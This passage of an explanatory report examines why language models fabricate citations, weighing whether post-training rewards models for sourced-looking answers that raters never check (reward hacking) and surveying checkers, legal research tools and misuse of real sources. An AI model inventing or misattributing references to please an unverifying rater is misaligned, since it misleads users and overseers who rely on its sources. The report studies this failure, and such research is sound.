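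The clearest of the four experiments changes only the prompt given to each model. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7% among post-trained checkpoints but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% among base models. The two changes differed by 47.8 points overall and by more than 40 points in each of the three fields.

The base models' fabrication rate of 0.8% mostly reflects answers with no citations. A base model treats a request for citations as text to continue, and these models often repeated the prompt. Naboulsi attributes their low rate partly to a failure to follow the instruction. So the low rate doesn't show that the models left out citations because they judged that they knew of no source.

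Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including the base and assistant versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. This base model behaved like an assistant, with a fabrication rate that rose from 47.8% on the bare question to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. He does not know why, though one possibility is that its training text contained many questions with obliging answers. With all fifteen checkpoints, the difference between base and post-trained models shrinks to 41.5 points, almost entirely because the base models' rate no longer falls much, while the rise among post-trained checkpoints hardly changes.

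Answer length explains only a small part of the rise in fabrication when a prompt asks for citations, although longer answers have more room for them. Post-trained checkpoints fabricated citations in 73.8% of answers when the prompt asked for citations, against 45.5% when it asked for three paragraphs.

The number of citations explains more of the difference between base and post-trained models. If each citation independently has a 50% chance of being fake, an answer with two citations has a 75% chance of containing a fake. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio for the difference fell from 6.8 to 2.3 (a ratio of 1 would mean that the request affected both alike). The demand for two references may also explain why the request raised fabrication for famous sources from 16% to 45% across all twelve checkpoints, since even a model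 that could cite the famous paper correctly needed a second reference.

By contrast, adding one sentence that told models uncertainty was acceptable reduced fabrication. Across the twelve checkpoints, it fell from 55% to 14% on non-existent sources and from 29% to 8% on little-known ones, where models most needed to hold back, but only from 16% to 11% on famous ones. The models were able to hold back, but often did not without the added sentence.

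### A scorer that counts citations, and a look inside the model

Naboulsi also built a simple program to imitate a rater who never looks anything up. It scores an answer on how many citations it has, how closely they follow a standard format, and how plausible the author names and venues look. He trained it on Tülu 3 answers, then used it to compare OLMo 2's base answers with those of the finished assistant. It scored the finished assistant's answer higher 86% of the time.

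That preference almost vanished when both answers had the same number of citations. The program then favoured the finished assistant 52% of the time, and 856 of the 904 pairs were ties. So it rewarded the number of references far more than their scholarly appearance. Because the program was not trained on raters' choices, the result shows that a rater who counted sources would reward the behaviour of post-trained models, but it does not show how many raters count sources.

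In the remaining experiment, he trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. He had planned to use a 70-billion-parameter model but had no money left for the computing. A probe trained on general true and false statements ranked a true one above a false one about 95% of the time, but it did no better than chance on citations. A probe trained on citations ranked a fake reference above a real one about 89% of the time on questions it had not seen, and the difficulty of the question explained almost none of this.

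The probe's success suggests that training could teach even this small model to recognise some of its own fakes. But Naboulsi read the activations at the words of the citation, after the model had begun producing it. Naser's program reached about 83% using only the wording of citations from other models, so the probe may partly detect features that a careful reader could see in the text.

### Why the answer is "possibly, but not proven"

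Naboulsi's answer to whether fabricated citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", partly because his main prediction failed. He expected fabrication to rise most steeply on little-known sources, where a model can't recall the reference and an invented one looks just as good as a real one. It rose about as steeply on famous sources, and with fifteen checkpoints it rose slightly less steeply on the little-known ones.

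The twelve-checkpoint result was inconclusive. The plan had called for 23 checkpoints, and with twelve the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had predicted, below his target of 80%. With fifteen the chance was 83%, so the second failure to find one is better evidence that no such effect exists. But it barely weakens the verification-cost hypothesis, which does not predict a steeper rise on obscure questions if raters look nothing up.

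The larger obstacle is that instruction-following would produce much the same results. If it were the cause, we would expect fabrication to depend on the wording of the request and to appear early in post-training, and it did both. Training on example answers, in which raters don't compare answers, accounted for 60% to 68% of the total rise in each model family. Preference training added another 12 to 16 percentage points, and the final stage changed the rate by less than two points in any family.

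Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, suggest why example answers could lead a model to fabricate references. They trained a small base model, Qwen 3 4B, on 2,079 examples, and varied only how many of the factual claims in the answers the model already knew. When it knew all of them, it later declined to write 214 of 500 short biographies, and evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in the rest. When it knew none of them, it declined 4, and evidence supported 39.1%. Training on answers beyond its knowledge seems to teach a model to answer even when it doesn't know. If the same is true of references, example answers that cite papers the model has not memorised would teach it to produce references it cannot recall.

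The best evidence for the feedback's influence comes from the preference stage, which raised the share of answers with a citation by 18 to 21 points. The share of those answers containing a fake citation rose by only 2 to 6 points. Under the verification-cost hypothesis, we would expect this if raters like sourced answers and don't look up the sources. It is also consistent with raters simply liking to see an instruction followed.

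It is also unclear how many of the raters were people. The Allen Institute's preference data for the newer OLMo 3 include pairs judged by a GPT model, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), and the institute probably did something similar for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. A model that judges answers without searching the web can miss a fabricated citation as easily as a hurried person can, but raising pay would not lead the model to check. The study is therefore better evidence about unverified feedback than about paid raters and their time.

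The percentages are rougher than they look. Naboulsi used databases and a language model with web search to decide which citations were real, and he alone labelled the citations used to test this method. On a sample of 150, chosen to include many fakes, the method had a weighted accuracy of 72%, while calling every citation real would have scored 55%. He found that 8 of 20 citations confirmed by the databases were fakes, so he sent 6,852 similar ones to the language model. The 47.8-point difference between base and post-trained models would be 33.5 points without that correction.

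The language model's standards also changed during the work. It classified 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and about half of the remaining 15,480, although the mix of questions and models had barely changed. In a test, Naboulsi found no sign that the change affected some stages of training more than others. The rise itself is therefore much more certain than the figure of 56.7%.

The study did not measure misused citations, because the judge's instructions had no label for them. It also covered only models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, which almost never said outright that they did not know. Assistants that often decline, such as Claude Opus 4.8, may have changed quite differently during training.

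### Other comparisons, and whether ease of checking explains them

Other researchers have compared factual errors before and after training, and their results conflict. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 short factual questions to the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 checkpoints and counted the wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. The base model gave 63 such answers. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after preference training and 852 in the finished assistant. Correct answers at that level of confidence also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions, but the share of confident answers that were wrong increased from about 4% to 13%.

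That result agrees with Naboulsi's, though the paper has weaknesses. Its tables are inconsistent about whether post-training raised or lowered overall accuracy. Much of the increase in confident errors also comes from chat formatting, the markers that identify text as a conversation. A Llama 3 assistant made 637 confident errors with the formatting and 108 without it, while its base model made 18.

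Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on a public set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell by 25% on average, and most of the drop came from the stage that trained the models on example answers. Anyone could check most of these answers in a minute or two. However, the preference data was not collected with truthfulness in mind. The models also became more agreeable, and their rate of agreeing with stereotypes rose from under 40% to over 80%.

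Preference training had the opposite effect in another study. Becker and colleagues asked successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 30.7% of the claims after training on example answers, 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% at the end of training. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then to 229. The number of supported claims stayed at around 5,000 while unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 4,500, so the model seems to have refused mainly when it would otherwise have made things up. On a broader set of 500 subjects, where it seldom refused, the share of supported claims hardly changed.

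Ease of checking does not explain this improvement well. Properly checking a biography costs several dollars, far more than looking up a reference, and the model still made fewer errors. It improved by learning to decline to answer, which the preference training for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 apparently did not teach.

A smaller experiment used feedback from raters who could check answers more easily. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, paid people $16.50 an hour to judge answers about a paragraph long. The raters had passages containing the relevant facts in front of them and spent about six minutes on each question. After ordinary preference training, the share of sentences without a factual error rose from 74.9% to 78.1%. In another version, raters marked each false sentence, each irrelevant passage and any missing information,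 and a separate reward model learned from each kind of mark. This version raised the share to 81.6%.

Preference training reduced factual errors when raters had the evidence at hand, and TruthfulQA scores fell when the preferences had little to do with facts. The contrast fits the verification-cost hypothesis, but the assistant in the first study also had the passages and could copy facts from them, while the models in the second had to rely on memory. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference comes from the raters.

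Wu and colleagues repeated the training without the reward for factual accuracy but kept the rewards for relevance and completeness. On their development questions, 73.5% of sentences were error-free before training on feedback. That share rose to 82.5% with all three rewards and fell to 64.0% without the factual one. Both versions used the same passages, so the missing reward caused the difference.

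This is a small version of the experiment Naboulsi says is needed, one that changes the reward during training. When the reward ignored facts, training made the answers less accurate. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and its task didn't involve references. The scores also come from the factual reward model itself, which was right about 78% of the time and will have inflated the results of the version trained on it.

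In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on questions with known answers, so checking took no human effort. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, then tested later checkpoints on them with multiple-choice questions. The models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to pick the false statement, compared with 0.17 points for false statements that had earned no reward. The increase occurred even when the reasoning had retracted the statement, and the models also became less likely to abstain. A reward based only on the answer, not its references, could reinforce invented references in the same way.

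## What happened when it became cheap to check that a source exists

A program can now look up a reference in about a second, but checking whether the source supports the claim still takes a person to read it, or a model, which often gets it wrong. Under the verification-cost hypothesis, misuse of real sources should therefore make up a growing share of citation errors as invented sources become rarer. The hypothesis is about lookups during training, but most of the evidence comes from lookups made while an assistant is writing or after it has finished.

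### How an automatic checker works

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that takes about 11 seconds for ten references. One model reads the PDF and splits each reference into title, authors, venue, year and link. The program compares these details with references it has already verified and passes any close match. For the rest, it searches Google and opens the top results, and another model judges whether the details agree with them. Titles must match strictly, but the rules allow variant spellings of names and preprints that later came out in a journal. If a reference fails, the program tries again with Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI records, and flags the reference as fake if it fails there too.

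The team tested the checker on 3,356 references from real manuscripts. They had manually marked 467 of these as fake, a label that also covers real papers cited with a wrong author or venue. The checker missed 23 of the 467 and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 genuine references, or about 5%.

That error rate matters a lot when fakes are rare. At the August 2025 arXiv rate of 0.39%, 10,000 references would contain 39 fabricated ones. The checker would catch about 37 of them but also flag some 500 genuine references. An author with 50 references could clear up the two or three false alarms in a few minutes, but an editor could not reject a paper because of a flag alone.

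Other systems did much worse on the same references. GPTZero's detector flagged 47% of the genuine ones as fabricated and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 48%, although GPT-5.2 had flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in a cleaner test set. Real reference lists have missing fields and odd abbreviations, and a checker that relies on tidy entries treats these as signs of fabrication.

Checkers also pass fakes that a database lists, and Google Scholar's phantom entries are not the only examples. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the text of the invented *Varghese* decision, with working links, when Judge Castel attached it to his order in *Mata v. Avianca*, then took it down within days. CiteAudit's checker compares only a reference's details, so it also passes real papers cited for findings they don't contain.

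### Dead and invented links

Many assistants now search the web and cite pages by address, and an address is even easier to check than a paper. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested every page that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to a set of research questions. They counted a dead link as a real page that had gone offline if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy, and as invented if it didn't. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" links were probably real.

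Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. The archive recognised none of the dead links from four OpenAI models with search, which suggests that these models sometimes wrote addresses from memory instead of copying them from pages they had found.

Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with plain search. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, and for OpenAI, deep research invented a smaller share of links than plain search did. In the table below, the last column is the product of the other two.

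| System | Links per question | Share invented | Invented links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113 | 13.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain search | 16 | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, plain search | 4 | 8.8% | 0.3 |

An agent's design seems to matter more than how much it searches. Rao and his co-authors suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect how it works.

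The researchers then gave three models a link checker, an 83-line program they could call while writing. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors left 10% to 20% of links undecided, so the true figures are a little higher. When the researchers opened a sample of the undecided links in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points.

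A checker helps only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected, in one case through 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. GPT-5.1 cited far fewer pages with the checker, about 11 per question compared with 46 in the main test. The two runs differed in other ways, but part of the improvement may have come from citing less. The checker never examined what the pages said.

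### Legal research tools

Sellers of legal research software adopted search early because their customers had read about *Mata*. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a legal database for relevant documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three of these tools. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Three law-trained graders marked all the answers by hand, and a fourth, who had not seen the marks, re-marked 48 answers and agreed on 85%. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted a refusal, or a correct answer without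 a citation, as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis's answers, 44% of Westlaw's and 46% of Practical Law's were hallucinated. These rates are per answer, so they aren't comparable with the share of references that are fake. An answer with ten claims, each 96% likely to be right, has about a one in three chance of containing an error, and Westlaw's answers were the longest.

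Most of the errors involved real sources. Of ten Westlaw errors the paper details, nine get real decisions wrong and one invents a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules. In one, Westlaw stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. In another, it mistook a defendant's promise for the court's ruling. Asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis offered a real opinion by another judge. Magesh and colleagues point out that on the sellers' narrow definition, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. They consider errors involving real sources potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open the source and understand it to notice them.

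The sellers disputed the results. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected in its *AI on Trial* that the first version of the study had tested only its Practical Law tool, which was never meant for research into case law. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times. When they were later able to test it, it did worse than Lexis. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports that the company then said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". LexisNexis also told Lerner, a reporter for Law360, that its internal research showed a lower error rate. Nobody can compare these internal tests with the published one without seeing their questions and how the answers were marked. Trick questions don't explain the gap, since the tools were most accurate on the questions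 with false premises.

A better objection is that the tools date from early 2024, before Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis released the current CoCounsel and Protégé, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes. The lawyer in *Farris* got into trouble using CoCounsel, but one brief can't show how often such problems occur.

In a newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, lawyers and librarians graded July 2025 answers to about 200 research questions. Three specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialist tools averaged 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of the sources cited. Westlaw and Lexis did not take part, and sellers could withdraw before publication, so the weakest tools may be missing. The source scores also do not distinguish missing citations from misused ones.

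### Real pages that do not support the claim

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of error is in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). The team ran 14 models as research agents and tested whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. A model made the last two judgments, and the team checked 50 to 100 of its verdicts on support by hand.

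For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. GPT-5.4 had one dead link in 2,159, but its sources supported 48% of its claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 77%.

The support figures are probably too low. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though the citation may have been for only some of them. The judge also counted unclear cases as failures. Even if half of the failures were mistakes like these, unsupported claims would still far outnumber dead links.

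Cited sources supported the models' claims less often when the models searched more. Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 make between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches, per question. As the number of calls rose, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6, though at least 92% of links worked at every setting. The researchers think the models mix up facts as they gather more sources.

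In 2023, Nelson Liu and others audited search engines that write answers with citations and found that the citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, according to Rao and colleagues. Half of the newer models do better than that and half do worse, but they were tested differently, so the comparison is rough. It gives no sign that misuse of sources has fallen the way dead links did when models got a checker.

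Making it easy to check that a source exists might even make misuse more common. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do when the right source is missing. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, with several descriptions of what that case decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir swapped the true description for one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer. Six general-purpose models picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those questions. The most cautious model, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong description in 30% of them, but it also declined 26% of the questions where the true description was an option.

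An assistant that is allowed to cite only real sources may cite one that does not fit when it cannot find the right one. Suppose it would have invented 20 of its 100 citations and misused real sources in another 20. If a checker rejects every invented citation, and the assistant replaces half of them with real sources that do not fit, the number of misused sources rises from 20 to 30.

Software can also check what a source says, but this takes more work and produces more mistakes than checking that the source exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested GPT-5 on excerpts from real appeal briefs with planted errors, along with model-written summaries of cases. With access to a legal database, GPT-5 took about 15 steps per excerpt and found 84% of the errors, including 83% of the misstated holdings but only 53% of the wrong page references. Its combined score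 for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its flags were wrong, even though a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. The share of wrong flags would be higher in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer.

### A reward that only real papers can earn

Developers can also build the lookup into training. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from published computer-science papers, removed the citation, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the missing paper. The model can take up to five actions to search Semantic Scholar, a large catalogue of research, read the results and choose a paper. It can choose only a paper that its searches returned, so it cannot invent one. The reward is 1 if it chooses the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise. Training compared eight attempts at each passage and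 made the successful ones more likely.

The reward takes almost no work to compute, because the original author has already done the reading. After training on 350 passages, the model picked the same paper as the author in 59.8% of 299 new passages, up from 49.4%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The model's searches found the right paper 68% of the time, up from 59%, and when they found it, the model chose it 88% of the time, up from 84%.

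But the reward doesn't depend on whether the paper supports the sentence, a check that Choi and colleagues leave to a later stage. If the original author cited carelessly, the model learns to copy the mistake, and another paper that would have served just as well scores 0. Admitting that no suitable paper turned up also scores 0, as in the exams that Kalai and colleagues criticise. For nearly a third of the test passages, the paper the author had cited never appeared in the search results, so the trained model could only choose some other real paper or fail.

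### Have the errors shifted?

Court records offer a little evidence of a shift. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 entries (42%) on Charlotin's list at the time of writing involved citing a real authority for something it does not support. Among the newest 50 entries at the end of May, 28 (56%) did. If both counts define this misuse in the same way, it is more common in recent cases than in the list as a whole. But the 50 entries cover only eleven days, and the difference is barely larger than chance would produce. The increase could also come from judges becoming more suspicious and starting to open the real cases.

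Liu and colleagues tested the models directly by giving 92 drafting requests to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT's free model. They checked more than 8,000 case citations, but only for whether the cases existed. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were fake, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models cite more cases per document, and they cite less famous ones, which are harder to get right from memory.

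The evidence is weaker for scientific papers because the large audits checked only titles. In those audits, fabricated references in medical papers were still increasing in early 2026, when any author could have checked a whole list in a minute. This goes against the simple prediction that fakes would decline once checking became easy, which assumes that people run the checks.

### Rules that say who must check

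Courts have started to require citation checks explicitly. UNC Law Library reports that in late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lookup is enough to confirm that an authority exists. "Accurately cited" could mean only that the name and page are right, or it could mean that the case says what the brief claims, which takes hours longer to check.

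Other proposals cover more than whether a source exists. According to Demir, Texas has proposed that whoever signs a filing should vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. California's State Bar has proposed making lawyers verify that authorities exist and are accurate. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that researchers also test how each important claim relates to its authority, since a real citation does not make a claim reliable.

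Nobody seems to have measured whether such rules work. Florida's rule is about six months old, and the fall in Charlotin's quarterly counts began before it took effect. It may have little effect on lawyers, since the five in *Lexos* broke a similar federal rule. A new rule gives people more reason to check only if it makes them think a fake is more likely or raises what they lose by missing one. Such a rule may have more effect on people without a lawyer, who make up most of those caught in the United States and may never have heard that a chatbot can invent a case.

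The best sign that it matters to assign someone to check citations comes from the ACL 2026 conference, where committee members found fabricated citations in more than 100 papers that ordinary reviewers had passed. The committee members, too, checked only whether the sources existed.

Legal databases may provide better data on the kinds of error. UNC Law Library says that Lexis plans to label each suspect citation in a court decision as an invented case, a false name on a real citation, an invented quotation or an invented holding. Counting those labels by year would show whether misuse of real cases is replacing invented ones, at least among the errors that judges notice.

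### Checking or knowledge

Another possible explanation is that search gives a model information it lacks. Magesh and colleagues compare search to an open-book exam, in which a model asked for the year of an obscure case can read the date in the database instead of guessing. On this view, invented sources become rarer because thin data is no longer a problem, and this would have happened even if raters had never looked anything up.

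The knowledge explanation accounts for the drop in invented citations at least as well as the verification-cost hypothesis. In the *ATTRICITE* experiment, confining the model to search results ruled out invented papers before any training. Google's much larger Gemma 4 31B, without that training, found the author's paper 72% of the time, well ahead of the trained small model. But if knowledge were all that mattered, misuse should also have become rare, and leading models still make claims that a page does not support even when they have it open.

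The link-checker experiment comes closest to separating the two. All three models could already search the web, and the checker added only a test of whether an address worked, yet dead links nearly vanished. Easy checking therefore does something that search alone did not. But the models used the checker while writing, with no rater involved. To test the raters' part, a developer would have to train two assistants with the same search tool, show lookup results beside each answer to only one assistant's raters, and then count both invented and misused citations.
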